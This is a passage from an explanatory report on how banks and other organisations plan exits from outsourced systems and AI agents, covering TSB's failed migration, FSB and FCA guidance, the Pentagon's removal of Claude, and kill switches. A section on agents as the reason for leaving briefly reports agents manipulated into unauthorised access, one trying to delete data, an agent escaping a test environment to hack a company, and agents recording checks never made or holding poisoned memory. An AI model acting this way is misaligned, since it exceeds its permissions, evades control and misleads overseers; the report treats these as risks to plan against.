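These are opinions about difficulty, and there is less evidence on the quality of exit plans. In the 2024 publication, banks reported that 12% of their critical contracts did not comply with EU outsourcing guidelines. They had not audited about 60% of these non-compliant contracts in the previous three years. The ECB warned that the true rate of non-compliance could be higher because the banks had assessed themselves. By the following year, the reported rate was about 10%. Neither publication gives the number of exit plans that banks had tested or the number that worked.

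Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks were lagging behind DORA's requirements, particularly on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. The ECB intends to check on progress through on-site inspections. The article also reports that changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents banks reported in 2025. Replacing a critical supplier is a very large change to IT systems, so even a well-planned exit carries some risk.

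### TSB leaves the Lloyds platform

TSB became independent of Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' IT platform. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's options under the contract were to stay on the platform until 2024, have another company run a copy of it, or migrate to a different one. The Register (2019) reported that TSB was paying Lloyds £200 million a year and hoped to save about £160 million of that by moving.

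The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new British version of Sabadell's own platform, which its IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. On paper, TSB had plenty of time for this planned exit, because it could have stayed with Lloyds for six years beyond the date it left.

TSB nevertheless set itself a deadline of November 2017 and worked backwards from it. When it became clear the project would be late, the bank decided to draw up a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing that plan, it announced that it would migrate in early 2018. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB had meant to run tests one after another but ended up running them at the same time or with a changed scope. The last of them finished the day before the bank decided to go ahead.

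By then, according to its statement about the migration, TSB had completed nine successful dress rehearsals and early transfers and run a pilot with more than 1,600 employees (TSB, 2019). It had already moved cash machines, card payments and some other services. When it moved the customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, every account arrived with the right balance.

TSB had not properly tested its two data centres working together. Both were meant to run at once, so that either could carry on if the other failed. SABIS proposed testing performance under heavy use in only one, and TSB's IT department agreed because a test across both might have disrupted services that were already live. The department saw the decision as purely technical. Nobody documented it or took it to the committee responsible for testing, so nobody weighed the risk of skipping the full test. The two centres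 turned out to have inconsistent settings. The FCA thought the full test would probably have found the problem, while the PRA said only that TSB had lost a chance to find some of the errors.

On the first Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. The success rate for the mobile app rose from 65% to 80%, but nearly half of the payments customers tried to make with it failed. TSB had staffed its phone lines for up to 50% more calls than usual, but a configuration fault left only about a quarter of the planned line capacity. Callers who reached the queue waited around 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Other customers went to their branches, where systems were also crashing. Which? reported in *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018) that up to 1.9 million customers could not reach their accounts online or through the app.

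TSB had also rehearsed for emergencies, but its exercises assumed that engineers would fix any fault within a few days. Its incident handbooks covered only the first 48 hours. It had not rehearsed a failure on this scale with SABIS and SABIS's suppliers, on whom it now depended for repairs. Once the data had moved, going back to Lloyds was practically impossible. TSB did not return to normal operations until 10 December.

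TSB had spent £417.3 million preparing for the move, The Register reported. For 2018, it recorded a further £330.2 million in costs and lost income after the migration, including £49.1 million in fraud and operational losses. The £330.2 million was slightly more than the bank had hoped to save in two years. The BBC's *TSB suffers £105m loss after computer chaos* reported that about 80,000 customers switched to other banks that year, 30,000 more than in 2017, and that TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS. By April 2019 the bank had received 225,492 complaints. In 2022 the FCA fined it £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The PRA later fined the former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourcing, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*.

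TSB's board commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the review's finding that the new system was "neither stable nor complete" and that SABIS was not ready to run it. The lawyers also criticised the decision to move nearly everything at once. Computer Weekly reported that they would have expected the board to see a full range of options, but executives had not presented any alternatives.

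TSB's board disputed parts of the review. It replied that the evidence it had seen showed the bank was ready, and that a key cause of the disruption was that data centres meant to be identical had been set up inconsistently. This is a fair account of what the directors knew, but it hardly weakens the case for better testing, because a test of one data centre will not reveal a fault that appears only when two run together. The services TSB had moved early were also simpler than the ones that failed, so their success was weak evidence about the rest.

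Replacing one fraud agent would be a far smaller job than moving an entire bank to a newly built platform, as TSB did. But TSB had years to prepare, a working service at Lloyds and the right to stay there, none of which a bank in a stressed exit would have.

### When every customer leaves at once

A bank's exit test can accurately estimate how long it would take to switch providers alone, but underestimate the time needed if other banks switch at once. For example, 20 banks might use the same provider for their fraud agents, and each might find in its own test that the best rival could have a replacement running in four weeks. If the provider then fails and the rival has only enough engineers to set up three new banks a month, the last bank will wait about seven months.

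A bank cannot learn from its own tests, even a live switch, whether a rival supplier could take on many banks at once, because the rival's engineers have time to spare during the test. If many banks had to switch together, they would also compete for the same consultants and temporary investigators. Banks that use different agents may face the same problem if those agents run on the same AI model.

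The ECB's registers suggest that banks could realistically end up queuing for the same replacement supplier. At the end of 2023, about 30 external providers received half of what large euro-area banks spent on critical outsourcing. Joint action could partly remedy this. The PRA's review of insurers praised proposals for insurers to act together if a shared supplier failed. For example, they might jointly pay to keep the supplier's staff in place for a few months instead of all approaching the same rival at once.

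Supervisors can see better than any one bank how many firms might need to replace the same supplier at once, because they can compare everyone's registers. The EU authorities collected the DORA registers in April and May 2025 and used them to identify the technology suppliers the financial sector depends on most. They published a list of 19 on 18 November 2025, according to the Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. The three European supervisory authorities now directly lead the oversight of these companies, under an arrangement that has been fully operational since January 2026. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate critical third parties, for which the financial regulators can then set resilience rules.

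Both regimes should make a critical supplier less likely to fail, but they do little to increase the number of engineers at its rivals, so banks still need their own exit plans. In the EU, PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) advises firms that depend heavily on a few of the 19 critical suppliers to expect more questions from supervisors about those plans.

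## How far do these rules carry over to AI agents?

Supervisors developed their exit rules with suppliers such as cloud companies and insurance administrators in mind. A bank that buys an agent is in a similar position, since it has a contract, a provider that could fail, and customers who would suffer if the service stopped. The rules fit less well when the bank has built the agent itself, or when it wants to stop using the agent because of something it did. Financial authorities have begun to issue advice on AI, and some of it covers exit.

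### The Financial Stability Board's two ways out

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. In Practice 12, which covers risks from outside providers, the FSB names two forms of exit strategy for important uses of AI: moving to another provider or continuing the service manually.

The imaginary fraud desk would have trouble with both of the FSB's forms, because its prompt suits one model and its investigators can't keep up with the alerts by hand. Any workable plan would also have to reduce the number of alerts, which a bank could easily overlook if it treated the two forms as a complete list.

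The FSB also treats retirement as a stage in an AI system's life and asks firms to reassess a use of AI when they scale it up. If the bank had reassessed its use when alerts rose from 500 a day to 4,000, it would probably have found that manual review was no longer a realistic fallback.

These practices are voluntary. The FSB calls them a "menu" and says they are not an international standard. It expects smaller firms and lower-risk uses to need only some of them. Firms must still obey local law, so a bank in the EU needs the exit plan that DORA requires.

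The final report came out on 15 October 2026. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, says the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they pose. The report now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to supervise higher-risk uses more closely. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) also reports revisions on documentation, transparency and third-party risks. Neither article mentions a change to the exit strategies, and DIGIT's summary of Practice 12 covers the same subjects as the FSB's June summary, including business continuity.

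Approval triggers could make a later withdrawal slightly easier. If the fraud agent has to ask an investigator before it closes any alert on a payment above £10,000, investigators will keep deciding large cases. But they will get no practice at the small ones, which would probably make up most of the backlog if the agent stopped.

The FSB also removed a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The old comparison would have been a poor guide to withdrawal, because an employee who resigns can usually explain the job to a successor before leaving. An agent can produce an explanation too, but it may not match how the agent reached its decisions.

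### Could people still do the work?

The manual option assumes that somebody can still do the job. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* objects that neither Practice 12 nor Practice 10, on human oversight, covers whether people still have that ability after sustained reliance on AI. EthicAI sells independent assessments of how organisations govern AI, so it stands to gain if regulators want firms to produce more evidence, but it says firms could carry out its recommendations without hiring an outside assessor.

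EthicAI also argues that a firm may be able to replace its provider but not the capability. Suppose three companies could each supply the bank with a good fraud-detection agent within a month. The bank could truthfully tell its supervisor that the provider is easy to replace. But if all three agents share a faulty model, the bank needs people who can review payments without any agent, and having three possible providers doesn't help it find those people.

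Banks across the sector may also lose the ability to work by hand at about the same time if they buy similar products and redesign their work in similar ways. They would discover the loss together when a provider they share fails.

EthicAI wants firms to keep a register of the work that depends on AI, check whether staff have kept their skills, and hold periodic AI-off drills, in which staff do live or realistic work with the agent switched off. At the fraud desk, a simple drill could give ten investigators a day's worth of raw alerts without prepared files. The exit plan assumes each can clear 12 a day. If each clears only 7, the whole team would clear 210 a day instead of 360, and the bank would know to correct its plan.

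EthicAI supports the objection with reasoning but offers no measurements of lost skill. The point about planning holds even if skills last well, because a bank that relies on manual work should know how much of it the staff can do. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI, but none of the 12 practices, as DIGIT summarises them, calls for a drill.

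### How much should supervisors prescribe?

There are good reasons not to write detailed rules. The FSB expects its practices to change as AI does, and a rule that suits today's agents could be obsolete within a year or two. The FSB also points out that avoiding AI has risks, such as leaving a firm less able to detect fraud. If every agent needed a full exit test, a small bank might keep an inferior fraud system to avoid the expense.

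The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other capital-markets firms, responded to the consultation on 21 July with a letter welcoming the FSB's leadership on the subject (GFMA, 2026). It addressed the letter to Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee in charge of the work and is the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Two weeks earlier, Bowman had called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

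Lighter requirements are sensible for an agent that books meeting rooms. But the bank decides which of its agents are low-risk, and a lower rating saves it work. EthicAI warns of this incentive and recommends that someone independent within the firm challenge each rating before the agent goes live.

Ratings can also go wrong without anyone gaming them. A bank may judge an agent by the harm it could do while running and forget to ask what would happen if it stopped. An agent that only prepared files for the investigators would look fairly harmless, but the bank would still need a plan for losing it.

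### What national supervisors have done

UK regulators do not plan to write AI-specific rules for finance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they think their existing frameworks, including the rules on outsourcing and operational resilience, already cover AI. The government supports this approach. Its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* argues that the main problem is now whether firms can find and apply the regulatory support available, rather than a lack of it. A UK bank that buys a fraud agent therefore can't wait for AI-specific rules before it writes an exit plan.

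Applying the old rules can still be hard. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) talked to about 140 firms during 2025 and found that they struggled to assess whether their suppliers' AI fitted their own risk frameworks. Such a firm would also find it hard to judge whether a second supplier's AI was better.

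On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice, to support safe adoption of AI. It drew the examples from its supervision, its contact with industry and the schemes in which it helps firms test AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), describes them as help with applying the existing framework. They include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). In late November the regulator added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for agents addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

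In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that address a different kind of over-reliance. According to EthicAI, they treat over-reliance on automated outputs without meaningful oversight as a distinct risk. They would also require firms to allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer too readily.

A bank can depend on a provider without depending on the agent's outputs, and vice versa. It might depend on one provider while its investigators check every file carefully, or keep contracts with three providers while its investigators approve everything the agents suggest. Traditional exit planning mostly addresses dependence on the provider. Dependence on the outputs matters too, because investigators who always agree with the agent are unlikely to be ready to decide cases alone.

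In the United States, the 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes agentic AI. If a bank buys an agent, the 2023 guidance on third parties still applies, because it includes all of a bank's outside relationships. If a bank builds its own agent, it must still operate safely and soundly, but neither document covers how to plan for the agent's removal.

### Where the comparison with outsourcing holds

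Early planning is at least as useful for an agent as for any other supplier, because some of the necessary information exists only at the start. Before the fraud agent goes live, the bank still has investigators who review alerts from scratch every day. It can time them, record which sources they check and save a few hundred finished cases as a reference set. This would take one person perhaps a week. Two years later, the bank could use those cases to test a successor or train new staff, but they would be very difficult to recreate.

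Exit triggers also carry over, and the human approvals that the FSB now recommends could add a new one based on how often people refuse the agent's requests. If investigators normally refuse 2% of requests and the figure rises to 10% in a month, the agent or the cases have changed, and the bank should find out which. A low refusal rate can also mean that people are approving requests without really checking them, and EthicAI notes that the FSB's draft asks firms to examine patterns of overrides for signs of this.

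An AI agent just as clearly needs an owner. In May 2026, Bank of England and FSB executives suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than a "human in the loop", a person who checks an agent's individual decisions (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). A hundred investigators could each approve the agent's decisions properly without any of them having the authority to switch it off.

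However, agents may need more than one owner. EthicAI recommends naming an accountable person for each class of action an agent can take. At the bank, the head of the fraud desk might be accountable for closing alerts, and the head of customer service for sending text messages. If the agent starts sending alarming texts at midnight, staff can then call the right person within minutes. The bank would still need one person who can withdraw the agent altogether, because the two heads could take hours to decide together.

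An impact tolerance also works for agents, because customers care how long their payment is stuck, not what kind of system reviews it. But a tolerance expressed only in hours doesn't cover errors, so a bank whose agent makes decisions needs a limit on those too. The agent closes 3,400 alerts a day. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, 34 suspicious payments that should have gone to an investigator go through each day. Every legitimate payment still arrives within 24 hours, so the bank stays within its tolerance while it loses money to fraud.

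### Where it breaks down

#### Agents built in-house

Outsourcing rules apply only when a firm uses an outside provider. If the bank's own engineers built the fraud agent, the only contract to which an exit plan could be attached may be the one for the underlying model. The FSB's two exit strategies are also part of a practice on third parties. This gap is large, since nearly half of the AI systems that UK firms rate most material do not come from outside providers.

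The UK's operational resilience rules partly fill this gap, because they protect important services whoever runs them. An in-house agent is also easier to withdraw in some ways, because the bank already has the prompt, the code and the case notes, and has no supplier to dispute their ownership.

But the bank also loses some protection. An outside provider usually has to give months of notice, whereas a technology director can move the agent's three engineers to another project without notice or an agreed transition period. The simplest remedy is for the bank to treat its engineering team as a supplier, with a written agreement on notice, documentation and handover.

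#### Behaviour that nobody specified

A contract with a call centre can require staff to answer 95% of calls within 30 seconds, and a replacement call centre can agree to the same figure. A contract for the fraud agent can set response times too, but most of the agent's value comes from how it judges cases, and much of how it does so is not written down.

Suppose a retired customer pays a builder £8,000 and replies hesitantly to the agent's text. The prompt doesn't cover such cases, but the agent handles forty of them a month in a fairly consistent way, which becomes the bank's policy without anyone at the bank having chosen it. When the bank withdraws the agent, someone has to decide for the first time what the policy should be.

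An agent's behaviour can also change over time. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the FCA's Mills Review points out that AI models may update continuously, draw on third-party inputs and produce probabilistic outputs, so the same alert might get a different answer on a different day. The review favours live monitoring over relying on checks made at deployment. A description of the agent that was accurate when the bank signed the contract may therefore be wrong by the time the bank leaves. The bank also can't expect a successor to match the old agent case by case, so it has to decide which differences it can accept and how many.

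Human contractors also use unwritten judgement, so using an AI agent differs from ordinary outsourcing only in degree. But a bank can keep some of a departing contractor's judgement by hiring some of its staff, as the better insurers planned to do.

#### A role that grows without a new contract

Supervisors expect firms to reassess their suppliers when circumstances change. In practice, a new contract or a higher bill is often what prompts someone to look. An agent's role can grow without either. Suppose the fraud agent had reached its present position in stages, and then gone further:

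| Month | What changed | Who agreed to it | New contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent prepares files on 500 alerts a day | The purchasing committee | Yes |
| 5 | It begins to close false alarms itself | The head of the fraud desk | No |
| 9 | The bank flags more payments, and alerts reach 4,000 a day | The payments team | No |
| 14 | The mortgage department uses it to check applicants' documents | A mortgage manager | No |
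| 20 | It gains the power to block a customer's card | The security team | No |

The purchasing committee assessed a tool that prepared files, but by month 20 the bank had an agent that two departments depended on and that could leave a customer without a working card. Each person in the table made a reasonable decision about one change, but nobody was responsible for reviewing all five.

A firm following the FSB's advice to reassess when scaling up would review the agent after the jump in alerts. It might not do so when the mortgage department starts using the agent, since that could add only a few dozen documents a day. EthicAI describes a similar problem, in which firms certify an agent for a permitted scope and then reuse it elsewhere, so the certificate no longer reflects what the agent does. It recommends monitoring the agent's actual use against the certified scope.

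The bank could reassess the exit plan whenever the agent needs a new permission, because an engineer or a security team normally has to grant it. The bank could refuse the permission until the plan's owner has confirmed that the plan still works. That would catch the changes in months 5 and 20, and probably the one in month 14. The rise in alerts needs no new permission, so the bank would also have to set a limit on alert volume.

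#### When the agent is the reason for leaving

Most exit plans assume the service is worth keeping until the last day. A bank negotiates a transition period, runs the old and new systems side by side, and exports its data. If the agent has become dangerous, each of these steps may make matters worse.

Supervisors have some reason to consider this case. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer describes tests in the FSB's final report in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without authorization, and one agent tried to delete data files. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters, in The Express Tribune, lists this among the incidents that have worried policymakers and reports that regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Both sets of events began in tests, so they show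 that agents can behave this way but not how often a bank should expect it in ordinary use.

A bank would deal with an agent much as it deals with a dishonest contractor, by cutting off access and then working out what was done. With an agent, there is much more work to check. The fraud agent may also have several hundred alerts half-finished when the bank stops it. Some customers will have received a text but not replied, and others will have replied but still be unable to make their payment. Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, covers this problem under its own heading in *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper that creates no new requirements. The paper treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes separately from testing whether the service can continue.

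EthicAI suggests that firms classify an agent's actions in advance by whether anyone can undo them. The bank can unblock a card in seconds, but it may never recover a payment it released to a criminal. If the bank has already classified the agent's actions this way, it can check the released payments first. It could also require human approval for the actions it can't reverse, or have the agent carry them out in stages.

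Data export also needs reconsidering. In a normal exit, the bank wants the agent's memory and case notes so that a successor can start with them. But if an attacker has planted false information in the memory, or the agent has recorded checks it never made, the successor would inherit that false information. The bank would have to rebuild the affected cases from records the agent could not change, such as the payment system's logs and the phone company's record of which texts it delivered. An ordinary exit plan might not list those records, because the bank would expect the agent's notes to be enough.

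## What has happened when organisations had to give up an AI system?

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed one company's AI from its classified systems while relying on it for military operations in Iran. Two courts examined the dispute, so the withdrawal is unusually well documented. Smaller cases show what happens when a provider ends access, or when a company decides it has handed over too much work to AI.

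### The Pentagon gives up Claude

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used them since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first model on the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). It also ran inside Maven, a military system that the software contractor Palantir built. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven used classified data to supply and rank targets in real time for the operations in Iran.

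A dispute over a contract term led to the withdrawal. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

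The department had more warning than a three-day ultimatum suggests. It had been arguing with Anthropic about the terms since the previous autumn, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The department also chose the date, which a bank with an insolvent supplier cannot do. Even so, it had no substitute ready. Before the break, an official conceded to Axios that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

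#### What the order required

In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. They had to start with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had complied. CBS News reported that only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work.

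Removing the most critical systems first is sensible if the supplier really is dangerous, but it leaves the least time to replace the systems where a botched replacement would do the most harm. The department also called Anthropic an unacceptable risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, though any organisation that distrusts an embedded system before it has a replacement will face much the same one.

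The deadline then moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the March memo implied a deadline of 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and extended the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge had blocked a week earlier.

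Many civilian agencies took days rather than months to withdraw Anthropic's AI. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services, which was disabling its version, told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". With an exit plan, they would have done this in advance. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, so the work stopped along with the tool. An agency can block a chat assistant at the firewall in an afternoon, but the military could not do the same with Maven during a conflict.

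#### Seven months to replace it

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shouldn't have rushed it.

The department signed a new supplier more quickly than it could replace the old system. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition in the Iran operations. Palantir had to substitute other models and rebuild parts of its software, according to Fine Day Radio, and developers were frustrated at losing agents they had built to process large amounts of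 data. The contract with OpenAI did not restore these agents, which were the department's own work, like the imaginary bank's two years of prompts.

Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that military users who thought Claude better than the alternatives were delaying the switch, and that others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. This is a problem for any exit plan, because people who expect a withdrawal to be reversed have little reason to rebuild their work on the new system. In this case, the lawsuits gave users grounds to expect a reversal.

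Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated that recertifying systems could take 12 to 18 months (Brandsit, *How much does AI replacement cost?*). By its own account, the US Defense Department moved faster. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the move off Anthropic in classified systems was complete and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

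It is harder to tell how well the replacement works. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither statement is a measurement, and both speakers had an interest in a smooth transition, since Michael wrote the memo that justified the ban and Palantir sells Maven. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, but the official attributed the difference to features missing from an unclassified platform, so the remark is weak evidence about Maven.

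The break was also less complete than the orders implied. In April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, a lesson banking supervisors would recognise. Fortune (2026) reported that in March he had described Anthropic as "deeply embedded" and said he needed redundancy. The dependence may have arisen because Anthropic, according to Fortune, had courted such customers more aggressively than its rivals, by sending engineers to work alongside them.

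#### What the courts changed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But her orders left the department free to choose another supplier, so the migration could continue.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover any supplier able to manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

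On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. As of early December, the ban under the second law stands and the department has largely or wholly moved to other models. A win for Anthropic would lift the ban but wouldn't oblige the department to use its models again.

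The litigation also addressed the government's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found that it could not, because Anthropic has no means to access, alter or shut down a model once the department or its contractor has deployed it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use AI "trapped in amber". Both points seem correct. A customer that runs a model on its own systems has time to leave, but its copy falls further behind newer versions every month.

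### When the provider ends access

Windsurf was a start-up that made a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On 3 June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch event that week that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep what it had for customers likely to stay.

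Windsurf kept going because companies other than Anthropic also hosted Claude and sold access to it. It bought what capacity it could from them and warned users to expect shortages. It withdrew Claude from free users unless they supplied their own Anthropic account, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The sale to OpenAI fell through. In July, Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought Windsurf, and direct access to Claude returned about six weeks after it had ended.

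Buying the same model from a second seller is the easiest replacement, because existing prompts still work. It protects a customer against a dispute with one seller or a shortage of capacity. It would not have helped the Pentagon, which had to remove the model itself.

Other cut-offs also involved rivals. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, except for safety testing and comparisons between models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. In January 2026 staff at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, another code editor. According to press reports, an xAI co-founder told them to expect to be less productive.

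A bank does not compete with AI developers, so it is much less likely to lose access for that reason. But a rival of the model's developer could buy the company that sells the bank its agent. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries such as China, wherever those companies operated. A bank could reasonably add a change in its own or its provider's ownership to the triggers in its exit plan.

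### When the user changes its mind

By its own figures, the Swedish payments company Klarna handed only part of its customer service to AI, though it is often cited as having replaced its staff and then changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

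Klarna kept the assistant in service while it recruited people, and the recruitment started as a very small pilot. By November 2025 the company was crediting the assistant with the work of 853 human agents, more than before the supposed reversal. Outside contractors supplied much of Klarna's customer service, so it could buy more human work from firms that still did it every day. The imaginary bank would have a harder time, because it would have to find investigators who knew its own fraud rules.

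Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but not its decision to use the bot. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and let the affected staff choose to keep their jobs.

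Both sides could have been right about the calls. A bot can take 2,000 simple calls a week while the total number of calls still grows, and the remaining calls may well take longer. The bank was wrong to cut staff based on the calls the bot handled without checking how much work remained. Because it reversed its decision within about a month, it didn't have to recruit and train a new team. Recovering would be harder for an organisation that discovered the same mistake a year later.

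### Notice given and time needed

| Case | Notice | Time taken | What carried the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 180 days, later restarted | About seven months | Models from other companies, including OpenAI and xAI |
| Civilian US agencies | None | Hours to about a week to switch off | Varied; some work paused |
| Windsurf | Less than five days | About six weeks until direct access returned | Claude from other sellers, and Gemini |
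| Klarna | Its own choice | Gradual | People alongside the assistant |
| Commonwealth Bank | Its own choice | About a month to reverse the cuts | Existing staff alongside the bot |

The Pentagon used nearly all the time it had, even though it set its own deadline, had willing replacement suppliers and could keep running Claude in the meantime. An ordinary company would probably have fewer classified systems to recertify, but also less money and less power to hurry its contractors. Windsurf managed with five days' notice only because it could buy the same model elsewhere. The imaginary fraud desk would have to return a large volume of work to people who had stopped doing it, which none of these organisations had to do.

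Few cases have been published, and those that have tend to involve public disputes. The Pentagon's migration left a detailed record because Anthropic sued, and Commonwealth Bank's mistake came out because a union fought it. Companies have little reason to announce that they replaced an agent without trouble, and good reason to keep quiet if they failed. The published cases can show what goes wrong and roughly how long a withdrawal may take, but not how often withdrawals succeed.

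## How is an agent stopped without leaving its work in disorder?

The US Defense Department kept Claude running for months while it moved the work to other models. But an organisation that suspects its agent of misbehaving may have to stop it the same morning. It then needs a kill switch, a mechanism that lets a person halt or restrict an AI system. Using one can take seconds, but at the imaginary bank it would leave 3,640 payments stuck by evening, along with whatever the agent was halfway through.

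### Why managers hesitate

Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that "the kill switch exists only on paper" if managers refuse to disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it. They want banks to decide in advance how the work would continue, whether by hand, by simple rules, in a reduced form or on another system.

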